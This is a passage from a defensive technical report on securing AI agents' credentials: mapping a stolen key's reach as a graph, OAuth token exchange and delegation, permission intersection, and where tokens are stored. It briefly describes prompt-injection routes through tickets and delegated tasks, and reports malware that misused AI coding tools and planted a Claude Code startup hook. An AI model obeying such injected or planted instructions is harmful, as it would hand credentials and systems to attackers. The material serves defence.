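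In 2025, GitGuardian scanned public code on GitHub and found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 (8.8%) worked when tested. More of them may have worked, because GitGuardian has no way to test many kinds of key. Its business customers on its US platform have 1.3 million unresolved leaked secrets that it cannot check automatically, and it rates 17,000 of those as critical. Private code is probably worse than public code, since GitGuardian found at least one hardcoded secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of the public ones.

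A count of working keys also gives little idea of the possible damage. GitGuardian lists the most common working secrets in MCP files as Google API keys (19.2%), connection strings for PostgreSQL databases (14%) and keys for the web services Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave Search (11 to 12% each). A thief with a search key can mostly run up a bill, while one with a database connection string may get access to every customer record and any credentials stored among them.

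### From a list to a graph

The inventory can be mapped as a directed graph, where each credential, system and token store is a point (node) and arrows join the nodes. An arrow runs from a credential to each system it opens, from a system to each credential that someone inside it can read, and from a token store to each token in it. A credential's reach is every node a thief can get to by following arrows from it.

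A simple procedure called breadth-first search computes this.

1. Mark the stolen credential.
2. Follow every arrow that leaves a newly marked node, and mark the nodes at the other end.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round marks nothing new. The marked nodes are the reach, and the round in which a node was marked is the smallest number of steps a thief needs to get there.

Each arrow needs checking only once, so a computer can search a map with millions of arrows quickly.

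The method comes from research on attack graphs, which show how an intruder can combine weaknesses to cross a network. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), a survey, identifies the privilege graph as the earliest kind. In a privilege graph, an arrow means that anyone who holds one set of privileges can obtain another. In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998), Swiler and Phillips described a tool that could examine either the risk to one asset or, as in mapping a credential's reach, all the possible consequences of a successful attack.

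Early attack graphs were hard to compute because each node stood for a possible state of the whole network. In one test with five computers and eight kinds of attack, the software ran for two hours and produced 5,948 nodes. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) replaced whole-network states with individual facts, such as "the attacker has a login on this machine", and needed at most 229 nodes for the same case. It assumed that once such a fact becomes true, it stays true, so the search never has to backtrack. This assumption, called monotonicity, cut the growth in computing time from exponential to polynomial. For stolen credentials, it holds until somebody revokes one, so a credential's reach is what a thief could get before the defenders respond.

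Ammann and colleagues also let an attack depend on several facts at once, and a credential map sometimes needs the same rule. A confidential client's refresh token works only with the client's own secret, so an ordinary arrow from the token to the CRM would overstate what the token alone can reach. The search should mark the CRM only after it has marked both the token and the secret.

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) is the closest precedent for a credential map. It mapped machines, user accounts and groups at one organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. An arrow from one item to another meant that whoever controlled the first could control the second. For example, an arrow ran from a machine to the account of an administrator who had logged in to it. The map showed that an attacker who took almost any machine could go on to take many others, even though each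 grant of access had looked reasonable at the time. The software proposed arrows to remove, and an administrator accepted or rejected each one. The accepted changes cut the number of machines from which a large-scale attack could start by 96%. This figure was calculated from one organisation's real settings, without actual attacks, but it shows how much access a company may be able to remove without stopping people's work.

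A map for agents should include everything a credential permits, even actions that the agent's instructions forbid, because a thief will not follow those instructions. The company also can't rely on predicting what the agent itself will do. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) prove in *SoK* that no checker can decide in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break a given set of rules.

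### The support agent's map

The customer-support agent from earlier has six credentials in one token store. The details below are invented. The company has finished its inventory and found two stray credentials. An engineer once pasted a personal cloud key into a ticket, and someone posted the monitoring key in a chat channel during an outage.

| Stolen credential | System it opens | Credentials readable there | Systems in reach |
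|---|---|---|---|
| CRM token | CRM | None found | 1 |
| Ticketing token | Ticketing | The engineer's cloud key | 6 |
| Messaging token | Messaging | The monitoring key | 2 |
| Monitoring key | Monitoring | None found | 1 |
| Provisioning key | Provisioning | None found | 1 |
| Cloud service account | Cloud control plane, only to add servers | None found | 1 |

The ticketing token has the largest reach, although it can only read tickets. The search from it marks the ticketing system in round one and the engineer's key in round two. That key has administrator rights, so the search marks the cloud control plane in round three. The agent's token store runs on the company's cloud servers, where an administrator can read it, so the search marks the store in round four. In round five it marks the store's other credentials, and in round six it marks the CRM, messaging, monitoring and provisioning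 systems.

The cloud control plane needs two nodes on this map, one for adding servers and one for administrator rights. With a single node, the agent's own service account would appear to open the token store, and the company might waste time fixing a path that does not exist. The same applies to any system where different credentials carry very different permissions.

The map also helps compare repairs. *VERA* (2026), a design for revoking authority among cooperating agents, calculates the effect of removing an arrow as how much it reduces reach. In this map, revoking the engineer's key takes five systems out of the ticketing token's reach. Replacing the monitoring key takes one system out of the messaging token's reach, provided nobody posts the new key in the same channel. A company could use these differences to decide which credentials to rotate first.

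Deleting the ticket would be a weaker fix than revoking the key. It removes the arrow from the ticketing system to the key, but anyone who already copied the key can still use it to access the cloud. GitGuardian found the same problem with exposed registries of Docker images (packaged, ready-to-run programs). About 18% of the registries went offline within weeks of its scan, but in several cases their credentials still worked.

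### One store or several

Companies often respond to a map like this by giving each tool its own credential. How much this helps depends on where they store the credentials. The three designs compared next cover the same six systems and assume the company has removed both stray keys.

| Design | Systems in reach after theft of one credential | After theft of one store | After theft of an administrator account that can read every store |
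|---|---|---|---|
| One shared credential for all six systems | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Six credentials in one store | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Six credentials in six stores | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Splitting a shared credential into separate tokens limits the damage when one token is stolen, such as through a leaked log file. It doesn't protect against someone who copies the token store, because the store gives access to every token in it. Drift's customers faced this risk because Drift held all their tokens, even though each customer had its own.

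GitGuardian's researchers found a similar concentration at Smithery, a popular registry that also hosts MCP servers. A flaw in how Smithery built its servers exposed a token with excessive permissions. An attacker could have used it to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers. Because customers' keys shared a host, the attacker could also have obtained the keys of thousands of customers, even if each customer's keys were properly separate.

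Six stores help only if no single account can open them all. Six folders on one server are in effect one store, and so are six secrets managers under the same cloud administrator. If the engineer's key turned up in a ticket again, and its administrator rights covered all six stores, the ticketing token would once more reach all six systems. The separation also fails if the running agent loads all six credentials into its own memory, because an intruder who controls the agent can read them there.

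### The chance of finding a key in the tickets

The map has an arrow from the ticketing system to the cloud key because the company searched that system and found the key. Before a search, the arrow is only a possibility. Many attack-graph tools assign each arrow a probability, which takes only a short calculation for tickets.

Let p be the chance that a ticket contains a live cloud key, and assume that tickets are independent. The chance that none of n tickets contains a live key is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

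Suppose p is 0.05%, or one ticket in 2,000. A thief who reads 200 tickets has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9995^200) of finding at least one key. A thief who reads 10,000 tickets, as many as the Drift intruder's queries could fetch at a time, has a 99.3% chance. The chance passes 50% at about 1,390 tickets. Limiting how many tickets a token can read therefore reduces the risk a great deal, even though the tickets themselves stay the same.

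The independence assumption is doubtful. People paste keys into tickets when something has broken, and one outage can produce many tickets. *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs* (Ahmed, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 software practitioners about secrets in bug reports. Of the 45 who gave a reason for the leaks, 20 named lack of awareness and 11 named urgency. None of the 50 used automated tools to check these reports for secrets.

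Data from developers' and build machines also show that secrets cluster on a small share of them. GitGuardian analysed 6,943 machines that the Shai-Hulud worm infected in late 2025. Most held ten secrets or fewer, but about 5% held more than 100. Such a distribution would be practically impossible if secrets were placed independently of one another and at the same rate on every machine.

Companies differ as well. The bug reports that Ahmed and colleagues collected showed about 12 leaks per 100 small repositories, but more than 30 per 100 among both the tiniest and the largest. The table shows how much this could matter, with the average rate at 0.05% in every row.

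| Assumption | At least one key in 200 tickets | In 10,000 tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Every ticket is independent | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| Keys occur in threads of five tickets, all with a key or all without, and the thief reads whole threads | 2.0% | 63.2% |
| Half of companies have a rate of 0.1% and the other half have no keys in tickets | 9.1% | 50.0% |

So 99.3% is close to the top of the range for a thief who reads tickets at random. But some cloud keys begin with fixed letters, and a thief who can search the tickets will search for those letters instead. The 9.5% for 200 tickets is too low for that thief.

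A company should measure how often its own tickets and messages contain secrets, because published studies do not supply that rate. Ahmed and colleagues confirmed 5,881 secrets among 54,148 candidate strings, or about 11%, but they had searched for reports containing words such as "token" and "secret", so the rate among ordinary tickets must be far lower. GitGuardian reports that 28% of the leaks it detected inside organisations in 2025 occurred entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, but this does not show what share of messages contain secrets.

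Checking a sample of tickets can also be misleading. By the same formula, if as many as 0.3% of tickets contained a key, a check of 1,000 tickets would still find none one time in 20. At that rate, an archive of 10,000 tickets would contain about 30 keys. Scanning the whole archive is safer and produces the list of keys to revoke.

### How maps go stale and miss paths

A map soon goes out of date because an employee can add a grant with one click, and some services let new clients register without an administrator setting them up. Zhou and colleagues found that 1,118 of the 2,428 MCP servers with OAuth advertised this kind of automatic registration. Old access also lasts longer than people expect. More than 64% of the secrets that had leaked and worked in 2022 still worked when GitGuardian retested them in January 2026.

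Dunagan and colleagues had the same difficulties, even with far better data than most companies have. Their three data-collection systems had taken several person-years to build, but they polled administrator rights only periodically, recorded group memberships as they stood when the data arrived, and could receive false reports from a machine that an attacker already controlled. The login data covered only about a week. The researchers assumed that any login they had seen would happen again, which slightly overstates the risk but avoids deleting a path just because it hasn't been used recently. The same caution makes sense for a grant that no agent has used for months, because it still gives access to the service until someone revokes it.

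Other paths will be missing from the map. Scanners recognise keys with a known format much more easily than ordinary passwords, and a text search will miss a password in a screenshot. Customers also can't see inside a vendor's systems. Before August 2025, a careful Drift customer could have mapped the path from Drift's token store to its own Salesforce records, but not the path from Salesloft's GitHub account to that store. Customers can allow for this by assuming that all the tokens a vendor holds might be stolen at once, and mapping what those tokens can reach.

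An access map also leaves out the route that prompt injection takes. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two graphs, one for authority and one for where content comes from and can flow. A customer who writes a ticket holds no credential and so reaches nothing on the support agent's access map, but the content graph shows the customer's text flowing into the agent, which holds six credentials. *AgentFlow* can search for such routes in an agent's code by checking whether text from a prompt can end up in the instructions sent to a sensitive tool.

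The finished map is also worth stealing, because it shows an intruder which credential to take first. Dunagan and colleagues studied only one organisation in detail because the data were sensitive, and advised protecting the database as strictly as the systems that supplied its data. The map should record where each credential is and what it opens, but not the credential itself. No agent that reads text from strangers should have access to the map.

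## Give each agent and each tool its own identity

If each tool has its own credential, one stolen token no longer gives access to all six of the support agent's systems. The company still has to decide whether each credential identifies an account that all its agents share, the employee an agent is working for, or both the employee and the agent. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identity, 45.6% run them on shared API keys, and the rest let them use credentials made for people.

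### Shared account, impersonation or delegation

With a shared service account, every agent logs in with the same credential, whichever user it is working for. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, internet standard RFC 8693) defines two alternatives. They are impersonation, where the service cannot tell the agent from the user, and delegation, where the agent keeps its own identity and the service can tell that it is acting for the user.

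| Design | What a thief gains | What the service's log shows | What it costs to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One service account shared by all agents | Everything the account can do, for every customer, until someone replaces the credential | The account's name, without the user or the agent | Little to set up, but replacing the credential interrupts every agent at once |
| Impersonation of the user | Whatever the user can do, within the token's limits | The user's name, as if the user had acted | Little to set up, because the user already has an account. After a theft, someone has to separate the user's actions from the thief's |
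| Delegation with a separate token per tool | The token's permissions at one tool, until it expires | The user and the agent, if the service records both | An authorization server that exchanges tokens, a registration for each agent and rules for each tool |

An authorization server can limit an impersonation token's scope or lifetime, or make it single-use, so a stolen narrow token may do less harm than a stolen delegated token with wide permissions. But with impersonation, the service cannot treat the agent differently from the user. Suppose the support agent works for Ana, a support engineer. If the agent's token identifies only Ana, the CRM cannot let her export the customer list while refusing the same request from her agent.

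Delegation also makes recovery easier, because the company can revoke the agent's access without revoking Ana's. But someone who steals a delegated token appears in the log as Ana's agent, so investigators still have to look for unusual times, addresses or volumes of data.

Separate identities mostly add administrative work. Ten agents that each use six tools need up to 60 sets of permissions, while a shared account needs one. The added traffic is small. An agent that renews six five-minute tokens throughout an eight-hour day sends 576 requests to the authorization server (6 × 96). However, the agents now depend on that server, and an outage stops all of them within five minutes.

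### Token exchange, step by step

In a token exchange, the agent presents proof of its identity and of whom it is working for, and receives a token that works at one tool. Suppose Ana asks the support agent to handle the customer's complaint about slow service, and the ticketing system accepts tokens from the company's authorization server.

1. Ana logs in, and the agent's application receives a token that identifies her, called the subject token. It can include a "may_act" field naming the support agent as a party allowed to act for her.
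2. The agent obtains a token that identifies itself, called the actor token.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the authorization server, names the ticketing system as the place where it will use the new token, and lists the scopes it wants. It also authenticates itself as a registered client.
4. The authorization server validates both tokens. It can use the "may_act" field to check that this agent may act for Ana, and it applies the company's policy to decide what to grant.
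5. The server returns a new token, typically without a refresh token. When the new token expires, the agent has to repeat the exchange.
6. The agent attaches the new token to its requests to the ticketing system.

The new token is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed set of named fields. Decoded, it might read:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "ana@company.example",
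  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "aud": "https://tickets.company.example",
  "scope": "tickets.read tickets.reply",
  "exp": 1796465100
}
```

| Field | Meaning | In this token |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The server that issued the token | The company's authorization server |
| sub (subject) | The party whose rights the token carries | Ana |
| act (actor) | The party using those rights | The support agent |
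| aud (audience) | The service that should accept the token | The ticketing system |
| scope | The permissions granted | Reading tickets and replying to them |
| exp (expiry) | When the token stops working, in seconds since the start of 1970 | 10:05 UTC on 5 December 2026 |

The standard makes sending an actor token optional. If the agent leaves it out, delegation is impossible and the agent gets an impersonation token that names only Ana. Even when the agent sends both tokens, the authorization server decides whether the new one names both Ana and the agent, so a company should inspect the tokens it gets.

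Jones and colleagues also don't require authorization servers to authenticate clients in step 3. They warn that without this check, anyone who holds a stolen token may be able to exchange it for others. A thief with Ana's subject token could then ask for a CRM token, a messaging token and so on, and the company would lose the benefit of separating them.

An agent should also request a separate token for each tool, because a token for several services grants every requested scope at all of them. Suppose the support agent needs to write tickets and read server settings. If it requests a single token with "read" and "write" scopes for both ticketing and the cloud, it can also read tickets and write to the cloud.

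The short lifetime in the sample matters because the exchange does not tie the new token to the old ones. If the company cancels Ana's login at 10:01, the ticketing token may keep working until 10:05. Some authorization servers may pass the cancellation on, but the standard does not require it.

### Why the cloud service refuses the ticketing token

Suppose a thief copies the sample token and sends it to the cloud control plane. To make the case as favourable to the thief as possible, assume that the cloud service trusts the same authorization server. The service checks the token in this order:

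1. The signature is valid and the issuer is one it trusts.
2. The time is 10:03, so the token has not expired.
3. The audience is the ticketing system, but the cloud service accepts only tokens with its own address in that field. It refuses the request.

The service rejects the token before checking its scopes. If it skipped the third check, only the scope names would protect the servers, and a general scope such as "read" might be valid on both. The protection therefore depends on every service checking for its own name, because a service that skips this check is exposed to tokens issued for all the others.

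The refusal blocks only direct use of the ticketing token. If the tickets still contain the engineer's cloud key, a thief with the token can read the key there, use it to access the cloud, and still reach all six systems.

Some connectors do not support such an exchange. The support agent's monitoring and provisioning systems accept API keys, and a key normally works only at the service that issued it, much like a token with one audience. The company can still create a separate key for each agent, so that the log at least identifies the agent. But the key does not identify Ana, and it may remain valid for years.

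### Identifying the running program

In step 2, the agent had to prove its own identity. If it does so with a stored key, that key is one more secret a thief can copy. Workload identity can avoid the need for a stored key. A workload is one running copy of a program, and SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone) is a set of standards for identifying workloads.

When the support agent starts, it requests an identity from SPIRE, the software that implements SPIFFE. SPIRE checks the requesting process's properties, then issues a short-lived certificate or JWT. The agent can present the JWT as its actor token if the authorization server trusts the company's SPIRE installation. Because each running copy gets its own certificate or JWT, a company with a thousand copies of the agent can tell which one sent a suspicious request.

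Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE and related work as the most mature way to authenticate agents, and note that HashiCorp's Vault, a product for storing secrets, now supports SPIFFE. They say its main limit is that it identifies a process without guaranteeing what the process will do next. A support agent misled by a malicious ticket still has a valid identity, and an intruder who can run code inside the agent's process can probably use that identity too.

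### Connecting tools that belong to other companies

The exchange with the ticketing system was easy because the system trusted the company's own authorization server. Salesforce and Slack run their own authorization servers. Normally, Ana would approve each connection on the vendor's consent screen. Those approvals do not pass through the company's identity provider, the service employees use to log in to their applications. The Vercel employee granted Context.ai access in this way.

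*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) proposes routing the decision through the identity provider. The specification is a May 2026 draft that expires on 22 November 2026. The grant, abbreviated ID-JAG, works as follows when the support agent needs the company's chat service.

1. Ana logs in to the agent's application through the identity provider, and the application receives a signed statement of who she is.
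2. The application sends this statement back to the identity provider and asks for access to the chat service. The identity provider checks the rules that the company's administrators have set and, if they allow it, issues an ID-JAG addressed to the chat vendor's authorization server.
3. The application presents the ID-JAG to that server and authenticates itself. The server checks that the ID-JAG names it as the only audience and that it names the same client that is presenting it. It then applies its own policy and issues an access token.
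4. The application uses the access token at the chat service.

Because of the client check, a thief who copies an ID-JAG also needs the application's own credential to use it. The access token from step 3 is more exposed, since it may be a bearer token. In the draft's examples, the ID-JAG lasts five minutes but the access token lasts a day, so a vendor that copied those values would give a thief much longer to use the more dangerous access token.

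The draft also does not fully cover delegation. An ID-JAG can name an actor, but Parecki and colleagues leave later specifications to define how the identity provider should check an actor token and whether it should include the actor in the grant. A vendor can be sure which user and client application a request comes from, but one application may run many agents. If the chat service logs only the application's name, the company cannot tell from that log whether the support agent or another agent sent a message.

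Identity providers and agent makers have started to use the method. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, a Model Context Protocol extension based on it, has been declared stable. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, under the name Cross App Access. Okta (2026) announced a beta for Anthropic's Claude on 18 June and counted more than 25 early adopters five days later. According to WorkOS, which sells login software, the general release in Claude covers Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Datadog, Figma, Granola, Linear, Notion, Slack and Supabase. WorkOS also reports that Microsoft's code editor VS Code has supported the extension since 3 June. Okta was still the only identity provider available when the extension became generally available in Claude.

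With this extension, an administrator can refuse a risky connection before an employee makes it, and one log covers every connector. The older route, where employees approve applications on a service's own consent screen, has to be closed separately. If a service leaves it open, what happened at Vercel can happen again without the identity provider's involvement.

With the extension, an employee's client connects automatically on first login to every MCP server that an administrator has approved for that employee's groups. This is the extension's main convenience, but an agent that needs two tools may start with ten. A company can avoid this by creating groups for particular jobs, though it then has more groups to maintain.

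### What MCP requires

An MCP server often sits between the agent and the service it uses, so two tokens are involved. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, requires the client to name the intended server in the "resource" field of every token request. The server must accept only tokens issued for it. For example, the cloud's MCP server must reject the support agent's ticketing token.

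The specification also forbids token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards the client's token to the service behind it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server that calls another service to use a separate token issued by that service's authorization server. If a CRM accepted forwarded tokens, anyone who stole a token meant for the MCP server could use it directly on the CRM and bypass any limits the MCP server applied.

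These rules have several gaps in practice:

- Authorization is optional in MCP, and many of the live servers that Zhou and colleagues measured did without it.
- The rules cover servers that clients reach over the web. A server that runs on the user's own machine and talks to the client directly takes its credentials from its environment, where other programs may be able to read them.
- Clients must send the "resource" field even to authorization servers that ignore it. Such a server might issue a token without the right audience. A compliant MCP server would then refuse it unless it had some other way to confirm that the token was meant for it, and a developer might be tempted to switch the check off.

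Scopes can also build up over a session. When a request needs a permission that the agent's token lacks, the MCP server responds with the missing scopes, and the client asks for a new token. Under the specification, the client requests the old scopes along with the new ones so that it keeps access it still needs. Suppose the support agent starts with permission to read tickets, then needs to reply to one and later to close it. Its token now covers all three actions, even if the agent has gone back to reading. Starting a new authorization for each task would keep the token narrower.

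### What the agent may do for this user and this task

A token with the right names in it can still allow too much. Surapani and colleagues describe two ways in which permissions can fail to match: a user may ask for something the company does not let the agent do, or the agent may have a tool the user has no right to use, as with Goel's company assistant. The usual rule is that an agent may do only what the user, the agent and the task all allow:

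effective permission = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions

The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, the items that appear in every set. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) similarly requires a system to check each action, at the moment of the request, against both the agent's own identity and the authority it has received.

Take Ana's request to fix the slow service. The permissions below are invented.

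| Action | Ana | Support agent | This task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read this customer's contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read another customer's contract | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Export the customer list | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Read a linked ticket in the legal team's queue | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Read the load on this customer's servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
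| Add up to two servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Restart the servers | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |

The agent can open the legal team's queue because it also works for that team. If the rule left out the user's permissions, shown in the first column, Ana could read the legal team's ticket by asking the agent about it. The rule can also interrupt work. Ana could restart the servers, and the task may call for it, but the agent has to stop and ask her to do it herself.

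Now the support agent delegates part of the job to a diagnostics agent, which must find out when the load began to rise. The diagnostics agent can receive only access that the support agent had, so the result column above is its starting point.

| Action | Passed on by the support agent | Diagnostics agent | Narrower task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read this customer's contract | Yes | No | No | Refused |
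| Read the load on this customer's servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Add up to two servers | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Restart the servers | No | Yes | No | Refused |

An intersection is never larger than any of the sets that form it, so each agent after the first has the same permissions as the one before it, or fewer. Suppose an attacker uses prompt injection to make the support agent write "restart the servers" into the narrower task. The diagnostics agent can restart servers for other users, but this request fails because the support agent didn't have that permission to pass on.

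Putting the task's limits into a token is harder, because a scope such as "contracts.read" usually covers every contract, not just one customer's. OAuth has an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which Parecki and colleagues support in their draft. It replaces scopes with structured entries that can name an action, a location and a type of data. In principle, an entry could also name the customer, but the receiving service has to understand it. If it doesn't, the company has to enforce the limit somewhere between the agent and the service.

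The rule also assumes one user. If a customer's ticket starts the support agent with no employee involved, the agent acts on its own behalf and the first column no longer applies. The company then has to tighten the other two, for example by limiting the task to the records of the customer who wrote the ticket. In a shared chat channel, by contrast, several people with different permissions may instruct the same agent, and everyone sees its answer. The cautious choice is to allow only what every member may see, but adding one trainee could then make the agent nearly useless. South found no popular protocol that supports agents shared in this way.

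### Chains of agents have no common format

RFC 8693 does provide a way to record the handover between the two agents. The authorization server places one actor field inside another, with the current agent on the outside:

```json
{
  "sub": "ana@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "diagnostics-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "https://monitoring.company.example",
  "scope": "load.read"
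}
```

This sample assumes that the monitoring system now accepts tokens. It must decide whether to allow a request using only the token's outer fields and the current actor. Jones and colleagues treat earlier actors only as a record, and the monitoring system may not use them in that decision. The authorization server therefore has to apply the intersection rule at every exchange and write the result into the scope. If it grants the diagnostics agent more access than the support agent had, the monitoring system has no basis for correcting the mistake.

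The standard also doesn't give common rules for keeping the chain intact from one exchange to the next. If the diagnostics agent belonged to another company, that company's authorization server might drop the inner field. The log would then show only Ana and the diagnostics agent, so an investigator would not learn that the support agent had made the request. Otsuka and colleagues say the central gap in accountability is the lack of a deployed standard for verifying such chains.

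Two drafts from 2026 propose extending OAuth to fill the gap. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe actors across several kinds of token and to label what kind of entity each actor is. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six formats for actor chains, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and whether a service can verify it. A company may want to hide part of a chain because the names reveal its suppliers and internal systems, but each hidden name makes a later investigation harder. Neither draft is a finished standard, and agents from different vendors will struggle to exchange chains until the vendors agree on one format.

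### Whether OAuth is enough

Researchers disagree about how much of this OAuth can handle. South says existing OAuth standards work well when an agent stays within one organisation's systems and acts while the user is present. They may fall short when the agent crosses between organisations, works alone for long periods or serves several people at once. South recommends building on the OAuth standards and warns against each vendor creating its own identity system, because developers would have to repeat the same integration work for each one and each would have different weaknesses.

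Otsuka and colleagues argue that identity systems for agents "must be designed from first principles". An agent can respond differently to the same input, anyone with a copy of the model can run it many times over, and by default it keeps no memory between sessions. For these reasons, they say, confirming an agent's identity does not make its behaviour predictable. An employee's login does not guarantee the employee's behaviour either, and companies deal with that through permissions and logs. The argument for a new design is stronger for chains of agents, where permissions and logs both depend on information that may get lost. Otsuka and colleagues also rate individual standards less harshly than their conclusion suggests, finding that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well.

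Ibrahim and Li object that a token's contents are fixed once a server issues it. In their example, an employee lets an agent read her email only while it is inside the company's network. A token issued there does not change when the agent moves elsewhere. They propose a live graph of users, agents and delegations, which the system consults on every request alongside the company's existing access rules. OAuth can achieve some of this with shorter-lived tokens, and a service can check which network the agent is on. But the service needs to receive the employee's condition, which an ordinary scope does not include.

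Surapani and colleagues identify a lack of limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions, another weakness that better tokens alone would not fix. The support agent may read any one customer's contract when a ticket calls for it. If it reads 10,000 contracts in a night, each request may pass every check described above, yet the agent has in effect exported the customer list. Stopping this requires a system that tracks how many contracts the agent has read. Amazon Web Services has moved in that direction with Dogwood, which McDaniel (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Beyond Authentication*, describes as stateful authorization for agents, meaning that a decision can depend on what has happened before.

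There is little experimental evidence to settle the dispute. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources chosen from about 180, and Otsuka and colleagues compared standards using about 80. Reviews like these can identify missing functions, but they cannot measure how much damage a design would prevent. Ibrahim and Li proved that adding their system preserves the existing access rules and that it grants agents only properly delegated access. They then measured the delay it adds on large synthetic sets of permissions, but those measurements do not show how the system would perform against a thief with a stolen token.

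The reasons to start with OAuth are therefore mainly practical. Ibrahim and Li designed their layer to work on top of existing access rules, so a company that gives each agent a separate token for each tool now could add such a layer later. Adding one to a shared service account would be much harder, because the requests do not show which user or agent made them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also starting from existing standards. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations can apply those standards to agents. NIST staff followed this with two blog posts, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) in August and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. In September,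 NIST (2026) also completed general guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The agent project is at an earlier stage. In mid-November, its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of the comments received and a collection of resources, and NIST was still asking what the project should cover and whether it should include a demonstration at all.

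## Store and bind tokens so that a thief cannot use them

Giving each tool its own token limits what a thief can reach with a stolen one, but anyone who copies a bearer token can still use it. The company can store the token where fewer programs can read it, or bind it to a private key or a network address so that a copy doesn't work elsewhere. It can also make the token expire sooner, though this helps less than people tend to expect.

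### Where tokens sit

| Place | Who can read the token there |
|---|---|
| Configuration file | Any program running under the same user account, and anyone who gets a copy of the file |
| Environment variable | The agent's process and usually every script or test it starts |
| Connector vendor's database | The vendor's integration service, and an intruder who gets into it |
| Vault | Each program the vault recognises, once it has fetched the token |
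| Broker | Only the broker, which makes the call on the agent's behalf |

Configuration files and environment variables are the most convenient places to store tokens, but also the least safe. The Nx malware of August 2025 searched them for keys and posted what it found to public GitHub repositories. GitGuardian (2025) counted 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines, though the number of machines is approximate because it treated each repository containing credentials as one machine. About half of the credentials still worked when GitGuardian checked them.

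GitHub soon deleted most of the repositories, but that did not disable the keys. On 28 August the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public. GitGuardian found 82,901 secrets in them, of which 11,168 worked, about ten times as many as among the secrets originally stolen.

The malware tried to use AI command-line tools in its search on 366 machines, but the tools wrote the requested file on only 95. Many of the tools refused, according to GitGuardian. The refusals probably protected few victims, because the malware also ran its own search, and any program running as the developer can read the developer's files.

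The Shai-Hulud worm used the same weakness to spread, since each new victim's machine might hold more npm tokens that it could use to publish infected packages. Wiz, a cloud security company, judged that the first wave, in September 2025, grew out of the GitHub tokens stolen through Nx. Securelist counted more than 500 infected packages in that wave. A second wave in November infected 796 packages, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025).

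In the files stolen in November, GitGuardian found 33,185 unique secrets, of which 3,760 still worked. Environment variables, local configuration and credential files were among the places with the most secrets. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on average, but that figure overstates how many copies a typical company keeps, because the worm had spread some GitHub tokens across many victims' files.

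By then most infections were on machines other than developers' laptops. GitGuardian classed 59% of the infected machines as build servers, which compile and test software automatically, and Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* attributes only 23% of infections to developers' machines. The exact shares differ, but a company that cleaned up only its laptops would have left many of the exposed keys in place.

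The August 2026 version searches more places, 469 by GitGuardian's count. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) reports that the malware looks for credentials for AI tools such as Claude, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. It also adds a startup instruction to the settings of Claude Code, a coding agent, so that the agent runs the malware when someone opens a session in an infected repository.

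### Vaults and brokers

A vault is a service that stores secrets in encrypted form and releases them to programs that prove their identity. It replaces scattered copies with one, records each retrieval, and lets the company replace a key without editing files on many machines. However, a program still holds the secrets it fetches in memory. If it logs in to the vault with a stored token, a thief who steals that token can fetch every secret the program can. The August 2026 worm searches for such tokens issued by HashiCorp's Vault. A program that logs in with a short-lived workload identity, such as SPIFFE's, does not need a stored token.

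A broker goes further and never gives the agent the secret. Suppose the support agent wants to read a ticket:

1. The agent sends the request to the broker without a credential.
2. The broker checks which program is asking and whether the company's rules allow the request.
3. It takes the ticketing token from its own store or a vault, attaches it, and sends the request to an address that an administrator fixed in advance.
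4. It returns the answer to the agent, after removing any copy of the token from error messages.

The address in step 3 is fixed because an agent that could choose the destination could be tricked into having the token sent to an attacker's server. The broker also has to run under a different user account from the agent. Otherwise, a hostile script started by the agent could read the broker's memory, and the token would be little safer than in an environment variable.

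If a broker holds the agent's keys, a malicious ticket cannot make the agent print them, but it can still make the agent ask the broker for things the rules allow. The broker's own store also remains a target. Ganesan points out that secrets in vaults and brokers are usually still bearer tokens, so anyone who extracts them can use them from any machine.

### Binding a token to a private key with DPoP

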